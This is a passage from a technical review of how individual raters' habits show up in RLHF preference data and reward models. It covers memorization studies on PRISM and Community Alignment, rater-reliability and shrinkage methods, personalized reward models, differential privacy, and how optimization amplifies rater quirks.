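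When only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, the reward models did markedly worse if they hadn't trained on the rater. They apparently leaned slightly against such answers by default, which doesn't fit the idea that reward models reward flattery.

The researchers also looked for features they hadn't thought of in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses the difference between two answers into a few features. Theirs had 32 features, of which about four were active for any one pair. GPT-5 described each feature from examples, and a smaller version of GPT-5 checked the descriptions on further pairs.

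In PRISM, the easily predicted pairs had long, neutral answers that did what the user asked. The most memorized pairs often had a very brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word, which agrees with the finding on length. The pairs that the models predicted moderately well, both with and without training on the rater, included answers that took sides on political controversies. Raters with different politics would choose differently between such answers. A model that had recognized the raters and learned their politics should have predicted these choices very well after training on those raters, so the middling result is weak evidence against recognition.

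In Community Alignment, the features were harder to tell apart, and many concerned formatting, such as lists versus continuous prose. The autoencoder initially produced many near-identical features, and the researchers got clearer ones only after also training it to predict which region of the map a pair belonged to. This second analysis is more tentative than the first, since its features differ between regions partly because the training required it.

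### Rater traits and a second round of recruitment

PRISM records its raters' age, education, religion, country and experience with chatbots, among other traits. Together these traits contributed about an eighth as much to predicted memorization as authorship did. In Community Alignment, rater traits ranked second, the result that looks most like memorization of people.

Most of it comes from one group, raters with at most a secondary education. They supplied 22% of the pairs, and the models predicted their choices less well than other raters' choices, especially when the models hadn't trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the rest in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment in September and October 2025, which Zhang and colleagues had aimed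 at groups that were underrepresented in the first wave that spring.

Education and recruitment wave are almost impossible to separate here. About 13% of the raters joined in the second wave, nearly all of them from this one education group. Only about 2% of all raters (perhaps 15 people) have the same level of education but joined in the first wave. The effect could come from education, from how the vendor found these people, or from any change in the task over the summer. The recruitment wave is a feature of the dataset, so a reward model that learned it would have learned nothing useful about a person or a chatbot's future users.

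The evidence doesn't establish Verhoeven and colleagues' conclusion that the reward models were memorizing this trait through the raters' prompts and choices. If the second-wave raters simply chose more erratically, the models would do worse on their pairs without training on them and somewhat worse even after training, which is what happened. The models would then depend more on memorizing individual labels, without having learned anything about the group.

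The design also makes it hard for a trait that many raters share to produce a high score. When a run leaves out one second-wave rater, most of the others usually stay in the training data. A model that had learned how this group chooses could then predict the absent member's choices, which would raise testing generalization and lower counterfactual memorization. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* found the same effect in text, where documents with many near-copies had low scores because the copies remained when one document was removed. The high scores in the second wave therefore point to something its members did not share, such as individual tastes or noise.

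The small contribution of rater traits in PRISM doesn't rule out quirks either. The analysis included raters' traits but not their identities, and experiments with named raters have shown that people with the same demographic profile can have quite different habits. A dislike of caveats that has nothing to do with age or religion wouldn't add to the contribution of rater traits. A quirk might be counted under another feature instead. If some people consistently prefer short answers, their memorized pairs would count toward the contribution of length. Or the quirk might be part of the variance that the features didn't explain (61% in PRISM and 67% in Community Alignment), which also includes noise from having only five runs without each rater.

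### Memory of the pair or familiarity with the rater

Each run leaves out whole raters, so a high score can come from memorizing the pair or from what the models learned from the rater's other pairs. Separating the two requires runs that leave out one conversation but keep the rest of the rater's data. Here are two ways the pair from the earlier example could reach 0.60.

| Probability of the rater's choice | With all the rater's data | Without this conversation | Without the rater |
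|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pair memorization | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Mostly familiarity with the rater | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The study has the first and last columns but not the middle one. (Leaving out only the pair would not be enough in PRISM, where a rater's scores for four answers produce six pairs. If A beat B and B beat C, a model can work out that A beats C without having trained on that pair.)

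Another complication with PRISM, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization (2025)* points out, is that its raters don't share prompts, so an experiment can't test the same prompts on new people. When a run leaves out a rater, it also leaves out that person's subjects and way of asking. Predictions may then get worse because the model has had too little training on, say, questions about Kenyan politics, rather than because it hasn't learned the rater's quirks. Community Alignment could help separate these causes, because it includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten raters answered.

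*LoRe* and *One Adapts to Any* report averages for something like the middle column. Apart from one doubtful result, they found almost no difference in accuracy between new pairs from training raters and pairs from new raters. This suggests that familiarity with a rater adds little on average, and that most of what Verhoeven and colleagues measured is memory of particular conversations. But *LoRe* trained only a simple scoring layer. When Feldman and Zhang tried to save computation by retraining only the last layer of image classifiers for each subset, they completely failed to detect memorized examples. They concluded that most memorization happens in the deeper layers. Verhoeven and colleagues did adjust the deeper layers, so their models may have learned things about raters that a scoring layer could not.

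### Variation within one rater's pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues recognize that their design could confuse differences between pairs with differences between raters. They think this is unlikely because counterfactual memorization varies much more among a single rater's pairs than between raters, but they give no figures for either variance.

The finding counts only against rater recognition that helps a model on most of a person's pairs. If a model recognized raters in this way, leaving one out would lower its predictions on nearly all of that person's pairs. Raters with unusual tastes would then have high scores throughout and typical raters low ones, so much of the variance would lie between raters.

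It is much less informative about a quirk that affects only some pairs. Suppose half the raters dislike caveats, and a caveat is the deciding difference in a tenth of every rater's pairs. Suppose also that counterfactual memorization is 0.6 on those pairs for the raters who dislike caveats, because the model has learned their habit, and 0.1 on all other pairs. Average memorization is then 0.15 for the raters who dislike caveats and 0.10 for the rest. The variance within raters is about 0.011, which is 18 times the variance between them (about 0.0006), even though the model has learned a quirk that half the raters share. If every rater had a different quirk of the same strength and frequency, the variance between raters would be zero.

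Random differences between runs also affect the comparison. They make a rater's pairs look more varied than they are, which inflates the variance within raters. But all of a rater's pairs depend on the same five runs, so a poor run can lower a whole group of them together, which inflates the variance between raters. It is therefore more telling that the variance between raters was small.

The scores could support a more direct test, with no further training. Among pairs in which the shorter answer won, the test would compare those judged by raters who usually choose the shorter answer with those judged by raters who rarely do. If the models had learned raters' habits, the first group should be easier to fit, because those raters' other choices also favor shorter answers. If the models had only memorized conversations, the two groups should be about equally easy to fit.

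### Small models and partial training

The reward models were small, and the researchers trained them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a limited number of added ones, here 22.5 million, or about 2% of the total. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained this way memorized less than models that performed equally well but had all their parameters trained. Using LoRA would therefore tend to offset the extra memorization from the two additional passes through the data, but it's hard to say which effect matters more.

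To test whether model size mattered, the researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each pair was in the training data for eight runs and absent from two, which raises the standard error from $0.5\,s$ to about $0.8\,s$. The two models' scores were strongly correlated, and the larger model memorized slightly more. Authorship, strength of preference and length were again among the best predictors. The researchers don't extend the conclusion to models above 10 billion parameters, and they didn't run the check on Community Alignment, where the only sizable rater effect appeared.

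Raj's 7-billion-parameter reward model was only about three percentage points more accurate on new PRISM raters than a version with half a billion parameters. But accuracy on new raters doesn't measure how well a model fits its training labels, and a larger model might use its extra capacity to learn many individual raters' habits that a small one can't.

The analysis is also correlational, as Verhoeven and colleagues say. SHAP explains the small network that predicts the scores, not the reward models, and the features overlap, since some models write longer answers than others. Finding the cause would require changing one feature at a time. *DynaCF (2026)* trains reward models to depend less on shortcuts by using simple rules to alter an answer's surface features while keeping its main content. This technique could be adapted to raters by rewording the prompts in one person's pairs in another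 person's style and checking whether the model's predictions follow the style.

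## Methods that estimate each rater separately

Researchers who know which rater gave each label can estimate the raters' habits directly, without checking whether a reward model picks them up. If a rater has stable quirks, an estimate based on some of the rater's choices should improve predictions of the rater's other choices. The size of the improvement is evidence of how strong these quirks are in the data, but it is only a lower limit because a method can miss some of them.

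### Estimating the answers and the raters together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates and the correct answers together when neither is known. They were working with medical records, where clinicians may note different things about a patient and nobody knows the true response. Their method alternates between using the error rates to weigh conflicting labels and estimate the likely answers, and using those answers to re-estimate each rater's error rates.

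A rater's error rates form a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. The matrix has two free parameters with two possible labels and 20 with a five-point scale.

Suppose three raters check six chatbot answers for factual errors.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Share of votes for "error" | Estimate after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
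| 1 | error | error | error | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | error | error | fine | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | error | error | fine | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | fine | fine | error | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | fine | error | fine | 33% | 29% |

The round starts by treating the share of raters who flagged each answer as the probability that it has an error. These probabilities sum to 3, so an estimated three of the six answers have errors and three don't. Rater 1 flagged answers 1, 2 and 3, whose error probabilities sum to 2.33, so this rater caught an estimated 2.33/3, or 78%, of the errors. The probabilities that these answers are fine sum to 0.67, so rater 1 wrongly flagged an estimated 0.67/3, or 22%, of the good answers. The two rates are 89% and 44% for rater 2, and 44% and 22% for rater 3.

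The other half of the round applies Bayes' rule to each answer. If $\pi_k$ is the overall share of items whose true answer is $k$, and $\phi^{(j)}_{k,\ell}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $\ell$ when the truth is $k$, then

$$P(\text{truth} = k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \phi^{(j)}_{k,\ell_j}.$$

Both values of $\pi$ are 0.5 here, so they cancel. For answer 5, the labels have probability 0.22 × 0.11 × 0.44 = 0.011 if it contains an error and 0.78 × 0.56 × 0.22 = 0.096 if it doesn't, so the chance of an error falls to 10%. Answer 6 also had one vote out of three, but its estimate stays at 29%. The difference comes mostly from rater 2, who seldom misses an error and called answer 5 fine.

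The new estimates replace the vote shares, and the process repeats until the numbers barely change. In the second round, rater 3's rates become 34% and 32%. This rater flags good and bad answers almost equally often, so the rater's labels now have almost no effect on the estimates.

Researchers still use the method. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to an AI system that reads each pathology slide several times. The adapted method finds the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without needing any correct labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the original method when several raters label the same items and make different kinds of mistakes.

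The basic model ignores how hard an item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. A rater who gets hard items will look worse than an equally able rater who gets easy ones. GLAD, a model described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, sets the chance of a correct label at $\sigma(a_j b_i)$, where $a_j$ is the rater's ability and $b_i$ is the item's easiness. A rater with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of easiness 1, but only 60% of the time at easiness 0.2.

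Two assumptions cause more trouble with preferences. The first is that every item has a true answer. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the method to decide whether people in video clips were bored, confused, engaged or frustrated, and the method produces an answer to such questions whether or not a true one exists. The second, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption, is that raters err independently given the true answer. If two of three raters share a taste for long responses, their agreement makes them look accurate and the third look careless.

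A confusion matrix also describes rater quirks poorly, because the only labels in a preference pair are "first answer" and "second answer". If the order is random, the matrix can show how often a rater departs from the estimated truth and whether the rater favors one position, but it can't show a quirk such as a dislike of caveats.

### Reliability in paired comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought the same idea to paired comparisons. Their method, Crowd-BT, adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. This number, $\eta_k$, is the probability that rater $k$ reports the true preference. With a score gap of $g$ in favor of answer A, the rater chooses A with probability

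$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(g) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-g).$$

This is equivalent to flipping choices at random, with a separate flip rate for each rater. At a gap of 1 in A's favor, a perfectly reliable rater chooses A 73% of the time, compared with 68% at a reliability of 0.9, 50% at 0.5, and 32% at 0.1. A rater at 0.5 has no effect on the scores, while choices from a rater near zero count as evidence for the answer they rejected. A reliability of 0.9 also caps the probability of choosing the better answer at 90%, however wide the gap, whereas a rater with a small multiplier on the gap would still choose correctly when one answer is far better.

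Fitting again alternates between estimating the scores with the reliabilities fixed and estimating the reliabilities with the scores fixed. It needs a good starting point, because inverting every score and replacing every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ leaves the predictions unchanged. Chen and colleagues start by assuming that everyone is reliable. In a simulation where raters were right only a third of the time on average, this produced an almost completely reversed ranking, with 10.9% accuracy. Checking each rater on five pairs with known answers raised accuracy to 89.7%.

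In a test with real people, 624 raters compared texts from a set of 491 documents and said which was harder to read, each making at most 40 judgments. Chen and colleagues scored the resulting rankings against the school-year levels already assigned to the documents. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly, and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 66.9%. Crowd-BT's 1.6-point gain over Bradley–Terry is small, but it estimated that about half the raters were perfect, which left few bad labels to correct.

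Crowd-BT would misestimate a rater's reliability if the rater's quirk appeared only with certain features. If a rater agrees with the others except in the tenth of pairs where a caveat decides the choice, the model will estimate that rater's reliability at about 0.9 for all pairs. It will then give the rater's labels too little weight on ordinary pairs and too much on those decided by a caveat.

### What fails with one label per item

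A model can sometimes separate a rater's effect on a label from the items' effect even when each pair has one label. In another of Chen and colleagues' simulations, 100 raters labeled 4,000 pairs, with one label per pair. The estimated reliabilities correlated at about 0.95 with the true ones, and Crowd-BT's ranking was about 95% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary model.

It worked because there were only 100 objects. Each appeared in about 80 pairs, so a rater's verdict on one pair could be checked against other raters' verdicts on the same objects in other pairs. In the reading test, each document appeared in about 52 comparisons. Chatbot answers, by contrast, usually appear in a single pair, or in a few pairs from one rater's ranking.

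If no two raters judge any of the same answers, the method can't separate reliable raters from unreliable ones, because setting every rater's reliability to 1 and scoring every chosen answer above its rejected partner fits the data perfectly. Dawid and Skene's model has a similar problem. If a rater flags 40% of the answers in a batch that nobody else has seen, the rater may have judged every answer correctly or may have flagged answers at random.

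According to the manual for the statistics program Stan, the model extends easily to raters who skip some items. Estimating such a model is harder than specifying it. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, it was unclear whether data with many missing labels could determine the error rates at all.

A reward model can partly substitute for a second rater, since it scores an answer using what it learned from similar ones. Its prediction is a useful check on a label only if the model did not train on that label. If the model has memorized the pair, its prediction will match the rater's label and make the rater look reliable whether or not they are. Even without memorization, the check measures agreement with the pool of raters, so a person with minority tastes will score poorly however consistent they are.

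### How far to correct one rater

Estimates for individual raters are noisy because most people supply few labels. Suppose a rater's scores average 10 points above what the pool would have given. Some of this is a lasting habit and some is luck. If raters' true offsets have variance $\tau^2$ and the rater's estimated offset has error variance $V$, the best correction multiplies the estimate by

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}.$$

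Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls each estimate toward the pool's average. Suppose the variance between raters is 25 and the noise variance $V$ is 100 divided by the number of ratings. After one rating, the correction for the rater's 10-point difference is only 2. After four, $V$ is 25, so $\omega$ is one half and the correction is 5. After a hundred, $V$ is 1 and the correction is 9.6.

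Raj applies shrinkage to reward models in a method called PEBS. It leaves the reward model as it is and fits a straight line for each rater, turning the model's score $r$ into a prediction of the rating that person would give:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j .$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is higher for generous raters, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is higher for raters who spread their ratings out. PEBS shrinks both toward the pool's values. Raj tested it on 1,394 PRISM participants, each with at least six ratings on the 100-point scale, and measured the error on held-out ratings.

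| How the model's scores become ratings | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The method in the last row does 8.58% better than fitting one line for everyone. Correcting only each rater's offset gives a 7.46% improvement, so most of the benefit comes from knowing that some people mark high and others low. Training on earlier ratings and testing on later ones still gave a 7.55% improvement, so these habits last at least as long as the study did.

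The 8.58% reduction is about 16% in squared units, in which variances add. Stable differences in how people use the scale therefore account for roughly a sixth of the variance that a line shared by all raters leaves unexplained. The rest could be occasion noise, reactions to particular answers, or mistakes by the reward model.

Shrinkage only partly protects against small samples. PEBS did worse than the common line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more, while separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to match the common line. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that shrinkage pulls people with few ratings hardest toward the average, which is a problem if they come mostly from underrepresented groups.

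### Using the scale differently and wanting something different

None of the 8.58% reflects a different choice between answers. The table shows how four invented raters might score the same pair.

| Rater | Answer A, with a caveat | Answer B, without | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 60 | A |
| Harsh | 50 | 40 | A |
| Uses more of the scale | 80 | 60 | A |
| Dislikes caveats | 55 | 65 | B |

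An offset and a positive slope can describe the first three raters exactly, but they cannot reverse the order of two answers. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where accuracy on pairs was the same with and without the personal corrections.

A slope changes how confident the model should be about a choice. With the corrections, the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so the gain came from a minority of cases. The slopes must be responsible, because an offset cancels when the same person rates both answers, though Raj attributes the gain to people with unusual offsets.

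Results on MultiPref, where raters compared answers on an ordered scale, are weak evidence that scale use matters little for choices. A formula that had predicted the benefit of PEBS to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of numerical ratings predicted an 18% gain on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj takes this as a sign that the method's statistical assumptions don't suit comparisons, so the result doesn't show much about how far MultiPref's raters differ in taste.

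### A set of weights for each person

A model of taste has to let people react differently to the same feature. Barreto and colleagues, whose bound on generalizing to new raters favored many raters over many labels, propose a reward-feature model that does this. A shared network turns each answer into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and each person $h$ has a list of weights $w_h$ saying how much each feature counts:

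$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_h .$$

Suppose answer A has one unit more than answer B of two features, thoroughness and the presence of a caveat. With average weights of 1.2 and −0.2, A scores 1.0 higher, and an average rater chooses it 73% of the time. For a rater with weights of 1.2 and −1.6, A scores 0.4 lower, and the rater chooses it 40% of the time. This rater's quirk is a single changed weight, which also applies to new prompts. If two answers differ only by a caveat, the average rater picks the one with the caveat 45% of the time, and this rater picks it 17% of the time.

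In practice, the model learns the features and the raters' weights together from preference pairs that carry a rater identifier, and nobody names the features. For a new person, the features stay fixed and ordinary logistic regression fits only the weights, which works with about 30 of that person's choices.

The main experiment used simulated raters. Barreto and colleagues computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and defined each rater by whether they like or dislike each property. This gives 8,192 possible raters, all perfectly consistent. The model didn't see the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. With ten examples from each of 500 new raters, it predicted about 70% of their choices.

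In one comparison, the researchers took an ordinary reward model, trained without rater identifiers, and refitted only its last layer to each new person. The refitted model did no better than the unadjusted one, so the features learned from pooled labels apparently did not capture what these raters disagreed about.

The simulation shows that the method can find quirks that are strong, perfectly consistent and expressible as a weighted sum, which is the form the model assumes, but it can't show that people have such quirks. In a second test, eight or ten public reward models stood in for the users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The researchers first removed every example on which two or fewer of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the data contained more disagreement than a normal sample. They suspect the method's advantage would be larger with real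 users.

### Gains with real raters

Results from people are much more modest. *One Adapts to Any* (January 2026), whose pooled baseline showed almost no gap between familiar and new raters, mainly presents a personalized method called Meta Reward Modeling. It too gives each person a weighted combination of shared scoring functions, but uses only two. Training looks for starting weights that predict a person's choices well after one small adjustment based on a few of those choices. It also emphasizes people whose choices are hard to predict.

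| Model | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per rater | Reddit, 150 pairs per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| *LoRe* | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base model | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The last row overstates the benefit of personalization. The pooled model seems to use the older base model, and the newer base model was 0.8 points better on PRISM and 1.8 points better on Reddit before any training on these raters. With the same base model, the gain over pooling is 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 to 1.2 points on Reddit. None of the five older personalized methods in the comparison beat the pooled model on PRISM, and their best gain on Reddit was 0.5 points. Meta Reward Modeling's gains are slightly smaller than the 1.4 points estimated for taste alone in the humor data.

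A one-point gain in accuracy can come from quirks that affect more than one choice in a hundred. When the average rater prefers A but a rater who hates caveats chooses it 40% of the time, a pooled model that predicts A is correct on about 40% of that rater's choices, and a personal model that predicts B is correct on about 60%. The personal model gains 20 points on those pairs, so if they made up 5% of all choices, overall accuracy would rise by one point. A weaker quirk that lowers the chance of choosing A from 73% to 55% doesn't raise accuracy, because A is still the better guess.

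The models also trained on only 100 or 150 pairs from each of the 40 Reddit raters, who had each labeled about 3,750. The small samples were meant to imitate a service that has little data on its users. Training on half of each rater's labels would be a much stronger test of how much the labels reflect stable individual taste.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report larger differences, but on artificial pairs. They had Gemini-3-Flash write one answer that met a user's stated wishes and one that avoided them. After training on such pairs, a pooled model picked the right answer 57.5% of the time on lifestyle questions and 60.9% on questions about society. Two of the personalized models scored about 67% on both topics, though neither beat the pooled model on arts questions.

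These gains are weak evidence of individual taste. An off-the-shelf reward model of the same size, with no information about the user, scored 67.0% on lifestyle and 71.9% on society. Human checkers also rated the rejected answers less helpful in general, by about 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5. Each user contributed only one question, so the benchmark can't show whether anyone's taste is consistent across prompts.

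### Memorizing people on purpose

A personalized model memorizes each rater's habits by design, and whether that is a fault depends on who gets the answers. If the rater who dislikes caveats is also the user, the model should have learned a weight of −1.6, but applying that weight to everyone's answers would impose one person's taste on others.

Separate weights can help prevent that. A developer who wants a single reward model can average the raters' weights, which gives each person equal influence no matter how many labels they supplied. Barreto and colleagues also note that a user's weights can be learned locally, apart from the large shared network, so one person's taste need not enter the shared model.

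Personal weights can also fit noise. With 32 weights and ten labels, many different lists of weights fit the labels perfectly, and most of them predict the next choice badly. *One Adapts to Any* reports that accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model's 64.4%, when each person's weights were trained independently instead of from a learned common start. Starting everyone from the same point and allowing one small step has much the same effect as shrinkage, because it takes a lot of evidence to move a person's weights far from the average.

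Researchers can tell a rater's taste from noise by using that rater's weights to predict their later choices on new prompts, then repeating the test with another rater's weights. If both sets of weights predict the choices equally well, the model has learned nothing about the individual.

### A formal limit on one person's influence

Developers who want the opposite, a model on which no single rater leaves a clear mark, can turn to differential privacy. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define a version for raters. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for the labels of one rater, all of which may differ. A training procedure $M$ protects raters at level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every set $O$ of possible trained models,

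$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing all of one rater's choices can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. Only the choices are private, and the prompts and answers are treated as public.

The definition also limits memorization. If $\delta$ is zero, replacing a rater's labels can change the average probability that the model gives to any one choice by at most

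$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

which is 0.46 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A drop from 0.90 to 0.30, like the one in the earlier example of counterfactual memorization, would be impossible at either level.

The simplest way to protect a single label is to flip it at random with some probability. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the probability of keeping the true label as $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. Flipping 10% of the labels corresponds to $\varepsilon = 2.2$ and lowered the accuracy of Wu's smaller reward model by 0.9 percentage points.

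That protects a rater who gave one label. If a rater gave $m$ labels, each label must meet the stricter level $\varepsilon/m$. With 100 labels and $\varepsilon = 1$, the chance of keeping the true label is 50.25%, so the labels are almost random, and a developer would need roughly 40,000 times as many as without flipping to be as sure of the average preference. Keeping the flip rate at 10% would instead raise that rater's $\varepsilon$ to 220, which gives effectively no protection. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this method, the bound on the error grows with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so collecting more labels from the same people makes the result worse.

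The alternative, AUP-RLHF, does not change the labels. In each training step, it averages each rater's update over all of that rater's labels, so raters who gave more labels have no more influence than the others. It then removes outliers and adds random noise to the combined update. With this method, more labels per rater reduce the error. In tests on writing with a positive tone and on summarization, AUP-RLHF did better than other methods that protect each rater's full set of labels.

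Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified reward model with fixed features, any method of this kind has a minimum error, part of which is due to privacy. That part is inversely proportional to the number of raters, while the ordinary sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. With ten times as many raters, the privacy error falls to a tenth and the sampling error to about a third, so privacy adds the least error when there are many raters and each has little influence.

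Differential privacy does not reduce pool bias, because a preference that most raters share remains when any one of them is removed. It may also suppress minority tastes. The noise hides preferences that only a few people hold, and a rater whose choices consistently differ from everyone else's is the most likely to be removed as an outlier.

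## Whether raters' habits reach the chatbot

Users see the finished chatbot's answers but not the reward model's scores, so a rater's habit affects them only if it carries over from the labels to those answers. Researchers have traced this effect for whole pools of raters and for a few demographic groups, but the evidence for individual raters comes mostly from calculations.

### How optimization enlarges a small difference in score

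When reinforcement learning uses a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting version, the ideal chatbot's odds between two answers to the same prompt are the starting odds multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the starting chatbot adds a caveat to half its answers to a certain kind of question, and average raters choose the answer with the caveat half the time. The rater who dislikes caveats, with a quirk of −1.4 in log-odds, chooses it 20% of the time. The last three columns show how often the ideal chatbot would add a caveat.

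| This rater's share of the labels | Labels that favor the caveat | Score gap | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.4% | −0.02 | 49.4% | 44% | 23% |
| 20% | 44.0% | −0.24 | 44.0% | 8% | under 0.001% |

When the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the chatbot adds caveats exactly as often as the labels favor them. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates the preference in the labels, so a six-point shift in them can nearly eliminate caveats. This happens because the labels record how often people choose an answer, while optimization favors whichever answer scores higher. Without a penalty, the chatbot would always give the higher-scoring answer, however small the gap.

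One rater's habit has the most influence where the other raters are indifferent, and much less where they have a clear preference. If average raters favor the caveat by 1.0, this rater, who supplies a fifth of the labels, lowers the gap to 0.69, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal chatbot still adds the caveat 99.9% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, and the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores.

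*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same formula to a shift that many raters share. If strain at work makes some of them favor reassuring answers, raising the overall preference for those answers from 50% to 53%, the score gap changes by 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chatbot would then give the reassuring answer 77% of the time instead of 50%.

The average shift is the same whether raters change independently or together, but it is harder to measure precisely when they change together. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, and their labels are only as informative as those of 48 independent raters. All these figures are illustrative, since the paper has no measurements of how often strain affects preference labels, or by how much.

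Optimization can also enlarge a reward model's errors. The model overrates some answers and underrates others, and optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, which tend to be overrated. Suppose real quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, and error accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. Then, on average, a fifth of the top answer's lead comes from error. Quality still improves in this case, but it can fall if optimization reaches unusual answers on which the reward model makes larger mistakes. The penalty makes reaching such answers less likely.

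### Which differences between raters cause the decline

When a developer optimizes a chatbot too hard against a reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined which properties of the labels produce this decline. The paper's simulator was meant to let researchers test training methods without paying for human labels, so its simulated raters had to produce labels with the same effects as real ones.

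Researchers first had 16 crowdworkers compare pairs of answers to about 10,000 instructions. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to improve a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. In one method, the chatbot wrote up to 1,024 answers to a prompt and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. In another, they trained the chatbot with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. As the optimization became stronger, people's ratings of the results improved at first and then declined.

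The researchers then replaced the crowdworkers with language models. The decline disappeared when a GPT-4 prompt was the only rater. It returned when the researchers used 13 simulated raters, built from three OpenAI models and a variety of prompts, and also flipped 25% of the choices at random. The 13 raters were meant to represent differences between people, and the flips were meant to represent each person's inconsistency.

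A further test separated the effect of the flips from that of variety among raters. Without flips, results kept improving as the number of answers to choose from grew, whether there was one simulated rater or 13. In this simulation, then, the flips, which resemble occasion noise, caused most of the decline, and variety among raters had little effect.

This is weak evidence that real quirks are harmless. The researchers mixed the simulated raters at random, so no rater's habit was concentrated on one kind of prompt. Only two of the 13 had instructions to follow a particular taste, one for long answers and the other for short ones, so their effects roughly canceled. No rater supplied most of the labels on a topic, which is where a quirk should have the largest effect.

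Dubois and colleagues tried several flip rates and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced a decline. With flips, a simulated label differed from the majority 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels and 26% for the simulated pool without flips. The simulation shows that random mistakes can cause the decline, but real raters made fewer of them, so other causes may have contributed to the decline with human labels.

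With only 10,000 pairs, randomly flipped labels don't average out completely. They leave scattered errors in the scores, and strong optimization pushes the chatbot toward answers whose scores are too high. Raters' labels can therefore make a chatbot worse even if it hasn't learned any rater's taste.

*AlpacaFarm* also contains evidence that a habit the crowdworkers shared reached the chatbot. They chose the longer answer 62% of the time. The chatbot's answers averaged 278 characters before preference training and between 496 and 683 after PPO with the crowdworkers' choices, depending on how long training lasted. Some of the added length may have been useful detail, so the change isn't necessarily a bias.

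### What a code-completion model can recite

A chatbot might also memorize the text of the preference pairs. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, using models that fill in missing code. They had a language model write 6,554 short Python programs, used these at different stages of training, and checked whether the finished model could reproduce them.

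They gave the model the code around a missing passage and compared up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its output with the original. They counted a passage as memorized if the output differed from it by no more than about 10% and a control model not trained on the programs failed to produce it. This criterion is a form of counterfactual memorization. They also excluded very short passages and passages that the model could largely copy from the surrounding code.

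Some of the programs included invented file paths with people's names, added to imitate private information. The table gives the results for these paths separately.

| How the programs entered training | Starting model | Ordinary passages reproduced | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| As text to imitate | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through a reward model | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
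| Through direct preference learning | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Through direct preference learning | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

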